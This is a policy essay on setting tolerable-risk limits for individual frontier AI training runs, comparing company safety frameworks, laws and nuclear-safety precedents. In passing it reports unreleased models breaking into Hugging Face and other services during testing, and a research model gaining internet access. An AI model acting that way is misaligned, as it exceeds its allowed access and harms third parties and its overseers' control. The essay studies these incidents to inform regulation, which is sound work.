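# Setting tolerable-risk limits for individual frontier AI training runs

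## What a risk limit for a training run would be

A tolerable-risk limit states how probable a harm of a given size may be before an activity must become safer or stop. Regulators set such limits for nuclear plants, aircraft, rocket launches and chemical sites, and tie each one to a convenient unit of the activity, such as an hour of flight, a year of running a reactor or a single launch. For frontier AI, the industry's name for the most capable general-purpose systems, an obvious unit is the training run, which is one planned use of computation to produce a new model or substantially improve an old one.

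Suppose, using invented figures, that a government decides all frontier training runs of the next ten years may together carry at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people or more. If it expects a hundred runs and divides this total risk budget equally, the limit for each run is about 1 in 1,000,000. A company that wanted to train a model would have to estimate the risk of its run and show that the estimate fell below this limit. Every quantity in this calculation is hard to settle, starting with the number of runs, which depends on what counts as a run.

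A risk limit for a training run needs both a probability and a severity, because risk combines the two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from an international guide for safety standards, which covers harm to people but not business gains and losses. A 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, but few people would treat them alike, so a limit has to specify which combination of probability and severity it forbids. A severity alone, such as "more than 50 deaths", only identifies the event to worry about, and a probability alone, such as 0.1%, is even less informative because it could apply to any event.

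### Three kinds of threshold

AI policy already has many thresholds, but most of them measure something other than risk. The debate about limits on risk itself starts with *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper examines how other industries use such limits and sorts AI thresholds by what each one measures.

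A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) is classed as one that may pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers predetermined safeguards. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach this level. *Path to Astra* reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the level required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place.

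Any example of a risk threshold has to be hypothetical. Koessler and colleagues imagine a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a specified amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a specified number of percentage points.

More computation tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, but both relationships are loose. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared, and testing the model alone cannot settle any of these. Computation is the easiest of the three measures to determine, because anyone with access to the plans can work it out before the run. Testers can examine capabilities only once there is a model, and estimating risk takes a great deal of guesswork. Koessler and colleagues therefore use computation as a first filter for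 models that deserve a closer look and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. They treat risk as the ideal measure, but one that nobody can yet rely on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view of biological threats in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which describes capability as easier to measure than risk and a better proxy for risk than computation is.

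This ordering creates a problem for a limit on runs. When a company decides whether to start a run, it knows only the amount of computation. It has to forecast the model's capabilities, then use that forecast to predict the risk.

### Two uses, and the case for each

A company or regulator can use a risk threshold directly, as a go or no-go test. The company estimates the risk of the planned activity. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company adds safeguards and estimates again, and it proceeds only once the estimate is within the limit. Most other industries use their limits this way. In milder versions, a company that crosses the limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could hold a veto, or run further tests with outsiders present. Some industries also set two limits and require operators whose risk falls between them to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

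The limit can also be used indirectly, to set capability thresholds in advance. Someone fixes the tolerable risk and then builds a risk model, a map of the pathways that lead from an AI system's abilities to actual harm. For biological weapons, the risk model should show how good the system's advice would have to be before the estimated deaths exceeded the limit, and which safeguards would bring the estimate back under it. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers those safeguards. The company then tests for the ability instead of estimating the risk again for each decision.

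Strictly speaking, only the direct kind is a per-run limit. The indirect kind uses a number to shape rules that apply to every run, without assigning a number to any individual run. Much of the case for risk thresholds applies to both kinds, but the objections are far stronger against the direct kind.

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons for setting a risk limit. The most important is that it addresses the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Second, a single unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company compare hacking with biological weapons and allocate its safety effort consistently, although they concede that estimates would allow this even without a limit. Third, a limit ties the estimate to a decision, so the company cannot ignore a worrying number. Fourth, setting the limit before making the estimate prevents the company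 from deciding that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Fifth, a limit lets the company choose how to meet it, so a regulator need not write today's safeguards into law while the technology is still changing.

But they say the main limitation is that the risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents, the most important accidents are rare and enormous, and some may take forms that nobody has thought of. Researchers also don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

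Their other objections have better answers. One is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and its makers can hardly answer for every consequence. A regulator must therefore specify which effects count, and the case for a limit is strongest where one event could do large-scale harm and no other firm is involved between the developer and the harm. Another objection is that deciding how much risk is acceptable means putting a value on lives and on future generations, which people will dispute. But companies already make that decision, without saying so, whenever they train or release a model.

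The remaining objection is harder to answer because it follows from one of the advantages. Once the limit is fixed, a company that wants to go ahead has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it can usually find a defensible way to do so. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, having regulators check the estimates, and assigning different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, to different assessors. These measures make manipulation harder, but they do not help if all the assessors are guessing.

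They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds now, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In either use, the risk threshold should inform the decision but not settle it, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. Regulators should take part, since they have the best claim to say what risk society will accept. This advice rules out a binding per-run limit for now, because such a limit is a strict decision rule. Anyone who proposes one has to show either that the estimates have improved or that the rule can work even with unreliable estimates.

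The estimates have improved only a little so far. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate company thresholds into expected yearly harm. They produced a worked model for cyberattacks but had to use their own illustrative values for success rates and attack volumes. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

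### What companies promised and what they wrote

Koessler and colleagues published their paper in June 2024, a month after governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul. At the summit, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model, without adequate safeguards, "would be deemed intolerable". Each company could define its thresholds by estimates of risk, but also by capabilities, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, so the promise did not commit them to risk limits.

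Most companies based their limits on capabilities. Their safety frameworks usually require certain protections if a model can do some dangerous thing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, catalogues what these frameworks share. Anterola and colleagues report that, of the twelve policies it covers, nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

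According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), these frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first marks the dangerous ability. The second is used to decide whether a model with that ability, now under safeguards, is safe enough to release or to train further. This second threshold could be stated as a probability. Another industry would define "safe enough" with a number, but the AI companies have mostly described it in words. For example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked at one of its safety levels whether its measures made the company "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no numerical criterion attached to that standard.

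The most thorough check is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management organisation SaferAI. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability, and none described a process for choosing a tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI named more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither said how probable such an event might be before it would stop. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither the probability nor the severity. The scores involve a good deal of judgement, and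 a company may do more in private than it commits to in public, but anyone can confirm from the frameworks, without relying on the scores, that the probabilities are missing.

The thresholds are also hard to compare without a common unit. Anterola and colleagues examined the cybersecurity passages of three companies. OpenAI's described what a model can do. Google DeepMind's referred to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which describes risk but gives no figures. Anthropic had dropped its cybersecurity category by February 2026. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

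Some of the standards can also change with what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found clauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic that take account of marginal risk, meaning the risk a company adds to what its rivals have already created. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, since its own contribution would then be small. Each step of that reasoning is sensible, but if every company follows it, the total risk can rise without any company being responsible. An absolute limit on the risk of each run would rule out this reasoning.

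In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still described the thresholds as largely qualitative or capability-based. It cited "meaningful uplift" as wording that points to a real danger but is too loose to enforce. OpenAI has been revising its rules since the summer. In August it said that its main framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Its long-term aim was a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. The decision would then be made for each run, as it would be under a per-run limit.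 On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared standards for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, but the limit they had in mind was again on capability, namely how far AI may outstrip people. They left the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

The law has the same gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The EU AI Act calls for measures that take the severity and probability of a risk into account, but doesn't specify what probability is acceptable. None of the AI companies and laws covered by the 2025 and 2026 reviews sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe from a single training run.

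Some critics want companies to state a number so that others can challenge it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to end in disaster, invites companies to quantify their belief that the danger is acceptably low. MIRI predicts that this belief will look poorly justified once others can examine it. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, wanted numbers to help companies set their rules. Publishing an estimate would serve both purposes, and neither strictly needs a limit.

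### Why the run is a tempting place for a limit

If a regulator wants to set a risk limit, the training run is a good place to apply it. There are few frontier runs, and Koessler and colleagues trace much of the risk to a small number of large decisions, the first example being the decision to start a final large training run. A regulator might be able to review a few dozen applications to start such runs, even though it could never monitor every use of a model.

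The runs are also expensive, so a careful review would add relatively little to their cost. OpenAI's recent conduct gives some idea of how much extra computation and delay a developer will accept. After its incidents over the summer, it required a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which according to Constantin takes roughly a fifth more computation. It also paused its largest run.

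Companies plan these runs well ahead and know how much computation each will take, so an authority can question them before the model exists rather than at release. Training runs are also easier to track than finished models, which can be copied onto a few disks. A frontier run ties up many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A handful of firms design nearly all of these chips, and the data centres that house them are conspicuous. An inspector who knows where the chips are has a fair idea of who could be training a frontier model.

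Another argument for limiting risk from the training run is that a model can do harm before release, when a limit that applies only at release would not cover it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The episode is a good reason to estimate risk before a model exists, but an equally good reason to distrust the estimate, since the developers misjudged the model even after they had built it.

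A training run is a convenient place to set a limit because it is easy to find and stop. Three tests determine whether it is the right place.

A per-run limit makes sense only if "the risk of this run" is one definite quantity, which a regulator could add to the risks of other runs and compare with a total. Such a quantity may not exist if most of the danger depends on what people do with the model years later, or on what rivals release in the meantime.

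The risk also has to be estimated closely enough to tell whether a run exceeds the limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000,000, an estimated range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 is too wide to tell.

The limit also has to be enforceable. Someone outside the company must be able to learn of a run before it starts, check its risk estimate and stop it, even when the company disagrees and a competitor is ahead.

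A proposal can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the quantity is incoherent, better measurement will not fix the problem. If it is coherent but nobody can estimate it for a single run, the limit may still be useful for deciding where to set capability thresholds.

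## Deciding what counts as one run and which harms to charge to it

Aviation regulators can set a risk limit per flight-hour because an hour is a fixed unit, but a training run has no fixed size. A company could describe the months of connected work behind a frontier model as one run or as twenty. Once a regulator has defined where a run begins and ends, it still has to decide which later harms to attribute to the run, since many of them depend on other people's choices.

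### Where a run begins and ends

Work on a frontier model usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume from an earlier one if hardware fails or the learning goes wrong. Most people would say that a run resumed after a hardware failure is still the same run. It is less clear whether it is still the same run if the engineers go back a month and replace half the data, and there is no technical criterion for deciding.

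After pretraining, the company trains the model further by fine-tuning it on a smaller, more specialised set of examples and by reinforcement learning. Several teams can start from the same checkpoint, so one pretrained model may branch into a chat assistant, a coding agent and a dozen unreleased experiments. One branch may be far more dangerous than the others even though they share most of their computation. If each branch counts as a separate run, it is unclear which run should be assigned the harms that stem from the shared pretraining.

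A company can also use distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much computation to train. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold, could yield a student trained with only 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below it. Epoch AI points out that policies usually count only the student's training, although most of the student's ability comes from the teacher.

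Models also shape each other less directly, by writing training data or grading another model's answers. A model that has picked up bad behaviour may pass some of it to models whose own training looked normal. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI's September training guidelines therefore ask developers to track every later use of a misaligned model (one that pursues something its developers did not intend) so they can undo the effects.

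Institutions differ on what counts as one training run. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the European Commission starts from the large pretraining run and treats everything the same provider does afterwards as part of one model's lifecycle. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk work before the "final training run", meaning the big run that follows the small experiments. OpenAI's guidelines apply to each frontier reinforcement learning run. A year of work on one model could therefore count as a single run under the Commission's approach and several under OpenAI's. Each choice is reasonable for its own purpose, but a numerical limit would mean something different under each.

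### How to split a run, and how to stop it

If the boundary of a run is unclear, a company can exploit it. Suppose the limit for each run is 1 in 1,000,000 and a project carries a risk of 3 in 1,000,000. If the company divides the project into four stages of equal risk and applies for each one separately, every stage passes at 0.75 in 1,000,000, although the project is as dangerous as before. A company could exploit restarts in the same way if each one received a new risk allowance.

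Training in stages and testing between stages is good practice. In August, OpenAI used smaller runs to check its safeguards while it kept its largest run on hold. A regulator should want developers to work this way, so it can't simply treat many small runs as a sign of evasion.

Splitting can also keep a run below a compute threshold, so that the regulator does not see it. In the simplest case, a company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, stops, and later adds the same amount again. Neither instalment reaches a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but together they total 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines subtler methods. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, train a new model on an existing one's outputs, enlarge a small trained model instead of starting afresh, or use less computation in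 training and more when the model answers questions.

The obvious remedy is to count cumulative computation. The EU AI Act does this, and the Commission's guidelines also count the original model's computation toward the totals for distilled and compressed models, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A stricter rule would count the computation of all a model's ancestors, including the models that wrote its training data. But after a few generations, almost every model a company makes would inherit most of the company's past computation, and the count would no longer separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones. Cumulative counting also doesn't determine how much risk each model should be allowed to pose.

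A regulator could instead give one allowance to a whole model family, meaning a pretrained model and everything the company derives from it. Restarts and branches would then share the allowance. But it is hard to decide which models belong to a family. The Commission's version covers work by the same provider and doesn't settle how to treat another firm's fine-tune of a published model. A company could also start a new family by pretraining again on data generated by the old family's models. And a family that lasts for years might use up its allowance early, which would block even a harmless update.

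The broadest option is to license a developer-year, with one allowance for everything a company trains in twelve months. The company then gains nothing by relabelling its work, but it could still move some of it to a subsidiary or a partner, so the licence would have to cover them too. A bigger drawback is that an annual licence loses the moment of decision that made the individual run an attractive unit to license. A regulator could keep that moment by making the company draw on its yearly allowance before each large continuation of training. This looks like the best of the three options, but the limit then applies to the developer, and the run only determines when the regulator checks it.

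### Harm during training, in internal use and after release

A model can cause harm while its developer is still training and testing it, while the developer's staff are using it, or after it has left the developer's control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups the company's safeguards in much the same way, with separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The distinction matters for a limit because different people can prevent the harm at each stage.

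Harm during training was mostly a theoretical concern until recently. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

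These events were far below any usual definition of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges that the July incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei worries that more capable models with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and the essay reports similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. But these incidents give little idea of how often a severe one would occur.

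The July break-in also affects the definition of a run, because it happened during testing, when the models were not necessarily learning anything. A definition that covered only the periods when the weights change would have missed it. A run must therefore include the tests that go with the training. OpenAI has come to a similar view of what it should monitor. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools, and that the new system covers tests as well as training.

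Internal use can reveal problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, then suspended access after seeing new kinds of failure. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI later restored limited use with new controls and had seen no serious evasion of them. The cautious rollout worked, but a risk estimate made before training would have had to allow for failures that even tests on the finished model did not find.

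After release, the harm depends much more on what other people do. It also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but cannot recall published weights. A company cannot recall stolen weights either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all these stages, since it includes harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model.

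### Charging a run for other people's decisions

If a regulator charges a run for everything that follows, the calculation might look like this, as long as all the probabilities are small:

risk of the run = risk in training and testing + risk in internal use + risk from theft + (chance of release × risk if released)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first three terms come to 0.5 in 1,000,000. The company has an 80% chance of releasing the model, and release would carry a risk of 5 in 1,000,000. The last term is then 4 in 1,000,000, and the total is 4.5 in 1,000,000. The run fails under a limit of 1 in 1,000,000. If the regulator leaves release out of the total and sets a separate limit for it, the run passes.

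There is a good case for not charging a run with the harms of releasing the model, because release is a separate decision that the company can make later, with a finished model to test. Charging for release in advance would also penalise a company that trains a model to study it and has no plans to sell it. But a company that has spent heavily on a model will be under pressure to release it, and a regulator that waits until then may find it harder to refuse. A sensible compromise is to charge the run for any release the company has already committed to, and for the risk of theft, since there will be no later decision about that. A limit on the run would then cover only part of the danger, and probably the smaller part of the danger from misuse.

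People who misuse a model are responsible for what they do, but the developer still bears a share of the responsibility. OpenAI's framework applies to models that will "materially contribute" to a severe incident, a test that several models can meet at once. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable, because several parties can each be fully liable for one injury. But if a regulator charges the same possible death in full to five runs, the total in its risk budget will be five times too high.

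A run may also speed up rivals, by showing them what is possible or by making them afraid of falling behind. This effect could be larger than any of the others, but it makes little sense to count it against a single run, because nobody can measure it with any confidence and, if the rivals' runs have their own limits, the regulator would be counting the same risk twice. If a rival is outside the regulator's reach, nobody would otherwise count its risk, so the regulator should consider it when deciding how large the total should be.

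### Absolute and marginal risk

So far the calculation has used absolute risk, all the risk that comes with a model. Companies more often ask about marginal risk, the difference the model makes compared with some baseline. This makes sense for misuse such as cyberattacks, which people launched before AI existed. It would be odd to attribute attacks to a model if they would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal risk for existing dangers like these, but not for new ones such as an AI system that escapes human control. They add that a limit should express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

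Which harms count against a run depends heavily on the baseline, and developers use several. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. For its biological tier on helping novices, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft also looks at open-weight models available today. Meta asks whether an attack would fail to happen without "this particular model". A dangerous model could pass that test because an equally dangerous one already exists.

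Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen companies with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The practice had spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. A year later, Anthropic had made that condition much broader. OpenAI's terms are stricter than most. The company must confirm that a rival has weaker safeguards, announce any change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

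That last judgement is difficult. A company rarely knows exactly what a rival's model can do or how well the rival protects it. Even if it knows both, criminals may not know which model is most useful to them, may find it inconvenient to switch, or may get more from two models than from either alone. Accidents tend to increase with the number of users. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is roughly double what it would be with only one model.

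A moving baseline also lets total risk climb in small steps, which critics call the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each new model may add up to 1 in 1,000,000 to the risk that existed just before it, and each adds 0.9 in 1,000,000. Every model passes, but after twenty of them the total has risen by 18 in 1,000,000. If the rule instead allows each model to raise the existing risk by 10%, and each does, the risk grows exponentially and is nearly eleven times its original level after 25 models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen (2025), warns of this outcome and asks companies to state whether their baseline includes existing AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that, for open-weight models, a comparison at the time of release also leaves out later harm.

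A fixed baseline, such as the world of 2021, prevents the gradual increase but creates the opposite error of overcounting harm. If ten models give a criminal the same help, each looks fully responsible for the resulting harm, and adding the ten figures exaggerates the danger.

A commenter on the forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* illustrates the accounting problem with a hypothetical in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. Whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of having failed to make it safe. The probability of human extinction with *n* developers is therefore 0.9 × (1 − 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>), or 72% for one developer, 86.4% for two and 89.28% for three. Each of the three can truthfully say that, given the other two, it adds only 2.88 percentage points, but these contributions add up to less than 9 points of a total risk of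 almost 90%.

The error comes from measuring each developer's marginal risk as if that developer had arrived last. If the regulator charges them in order of arrival, the charges are 72 points for the first, 14.4 for the second and 2.88 for the third, which add up to exactly 89.28. Marginal risk is therefore compatible with a budget, but only if somebody keeps a running total and never resets it. Each developer's charge then depends heavily on order of arrival, which the first developer will consider unfair. In this example, though, the first charge would use up any reasonable budget, so there would be no second charge.

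### When a run replaces a worse one

Adding up the risks can also be unfair to a cautious developer. Suppose a careless company is about to train a model with a risk of 5 in 1,000,000, and a careful one could train an equivalent model with a risk of 2 in 1,000,000. If the careful run replaces the careless one, the total risk falls by 3 in 1,000,000, but a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per run would still forbid the careful run. Amodei has long made a broader version of this argument, that if careful developers stand aside, they may leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

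The argument works only if the worse run does not happen. If both companies go ahead, the total is 7, and the careful run has made things worse. Rivals seldom cancel a model because another company has built a safer one, and they may well speed up their own work. Amodei now also argues that the industry must slow down, which suggests that building carefully has not been enough.

A claim that a new model will replace an older one is more credible when the same company owns both. If the company runs the old model only on its own servers, it can switch that model off when the safer successor is ready, and an inspector can confirm that it has done so. A regulator could reasonably subtract the old model's remaining risk from the risk counted against the new run. It should subtract nothing for a model whose weights have been published, because those weights stay in use whatever the developer does,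 or for a rival's run that the applicant only hopes to prevent.

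## How regulators of other hazards chose their numbers

After deciding what counts as a run and which harms to attribute to it, a regulator still needs a number to compare the risk with. This number can't simply be calculated, because it depends on how much danger people should bear and for what benefit. Regulators of reactors, factories and railways have made that choice many times. Some compared the new risk with everyday ones or defined a range between intolerable and trivial risks. Others put a price on small reductions in risk or required new systems to be as safe as old ones. Few of the resulting numbers are as strictly binding as outsiders tend to assume.

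### A thousandth of the risk people already face

American law requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection", and Congress left the regulator to define it. For two decades the regulator defined it without numbers. Engineers imagined certain bad accidents, designed conservatively against them and added several independent barriers, an approach called defence in depth. Nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975.

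In response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to spell out its safety philosophy, and the agency's own advisory committee of reactor experts urged it to set quantitative goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, describes the seven years of drafts, public workshops and trial use that followed.

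The commissioners adopted the final goals in August 1986. They started with a principle in words, that nobody should bear a significant additional risk to life and health because of a nuclear plant, and then gave it two numerical tests:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
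- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Guidance the NRC endorsed in 2020 turns these into yearly limits of 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. If an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident is about 5 in 10,000, a thousandth of that is 5 in 10 million.

Someone still has to choose the fraction used in the comparison. The commissioners thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about it. They also said that a plant above 0.1% would not necessarily pose a significant additional risk. Many people in the industry had argued for 1%, and the accident statistics could not show that they were wrong.

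The benefit of nuclear plants was electricity, and the commissioners compared them with other ways of producing it. Another of their goals was that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of "viable competing technologies", which in practice mostly meant coal. The advisory committee had estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount, with a goal of fewer than two.

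### Working targets for engineers

An engineer can't easily check a design against a neighbour's risk of cancer, which also depends on the weather, the evacuation and who lives nearby. The NRC therefore uses targets for earlier events in an accident. The best known is that severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The advisory committee also wanted the containment building to fail in fewer than one in ten such accidents. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which is also the guideline NRC staff later set for a large early release, meaning an escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

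The staff checked this guideline against existing risk studies and concluded that it was strict enough to meet the goal for early deaths. The numbers are consistent if a large early release would kill, on average, about one in twenty people within a mile, since a twentieth of 1 in 100,000 is 5 in 10 million.

The NRC had earlier tried and abandoned another working target. Its 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define a large release. After years of trying to define it, the staff reported in 1993 that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the commissioners let them stop. The NRC discovered the mismatch only because it had a numerical goal to check against. AI capability thresholds are also stand-ins for risk, and without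 such a goal they could be just as far off, in either direction, and nobody would notice.

A plant does not have to meet any of these numbers to get a licence. In 1990 the commissioners said that risk estimates were still too uncertain for that. The commission uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough for plants as a class. Koessler and colleagues call US nuclear regulators an exception among industries because the regulators use risk limits to decide what safety measures to require. The same paper recommends a similar, indirect use of risk limits for AI.

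A nuclear plant that exceeds a risk target doesn't have to close. Under guidance from the late 1990s, if its owner asks to change its licence, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects the change to reduce the risk or leave it the same. The NRC can order improvements beyond what adequate protection requires only if they would increase safety substantially and the gain would justify the cost.

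The goals also don't account for how many people live near a plant, because both numerical tests measure the risk to an individual. They don't cover contaminated land either, and after the 2011 Fukushima accident the commissioners chose to update their guidance on economic losses instead of adding a goal. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because there was "no basis for measuring risk" in such cases. A similar omission would be far more serious for AI, where deliberate misuse accounts for much of the danger.

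### Whether people accept the risks they live with

The NRC's comparison uses existing risks as a guide to what people will tolerate. The engineer Chauncey Starr had set out the classic version of this idea in a 1969 article, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. Starr assumed that society had reached a rough balance between risks and benefits through long trial and error, so accident statistics would show what people found acceptable. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimates of benefit and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose the activity. The acceptable risk also seemed to increase with roughly the cube of the benefit.

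By 1981 Starr, then at the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, had proposed an upper limit on reactor risk of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, about the level of the risks of routine living. Designers would aim for a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, and the wide gap between the two figures would leave room for error in the estimates. Starr also argued that owners' wish to protect their investment could constrain them more strictly than public safety rules. The regulator would then need to concentrate on features that protect the public but not the plant, such as the containment building. This argument applies poorly to AI misuse, because a meltdown destroys the owner's reactor but a company doesn't lose its model when the model helps a stranger attack a hospital.

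The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues challenged Starr's inference in 1978, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* They asked 76 people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how safe each should be. Participants thought many of the existing risks were too high. They were living with risks they had not approved of, perhaps because they had never had a say or did not know how large the risks were.

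In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff and several co-authors argued that people accept options rather than risks, and that each option comes with a risk, a cost and a benefit. A medicine that kills 1 patient in 10,000 may be acceptable when it is the only treatment and unacceptable once a safer one is available, even though its risk hasn't changed. It also matters who bears the harm. A dam endangers the people just below it, while much of the benefit goes to people who live further away, and an average over both groups hides the unfairness.

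I find no good reply to this objection if the statistics alone are supposed to settle the matter. The NRC's comparison with other ways of generating electricity partly answers it, because those are alternatives to nuclear power. For a training run, the alternatives might be a smaller run, a later one with better safeguards or no run at all, and a fixed limit does not depend on which of these are available.

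### Bands of tolerability

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public planning inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public could debate them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. In 2001, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended HSE's approach to other industries.

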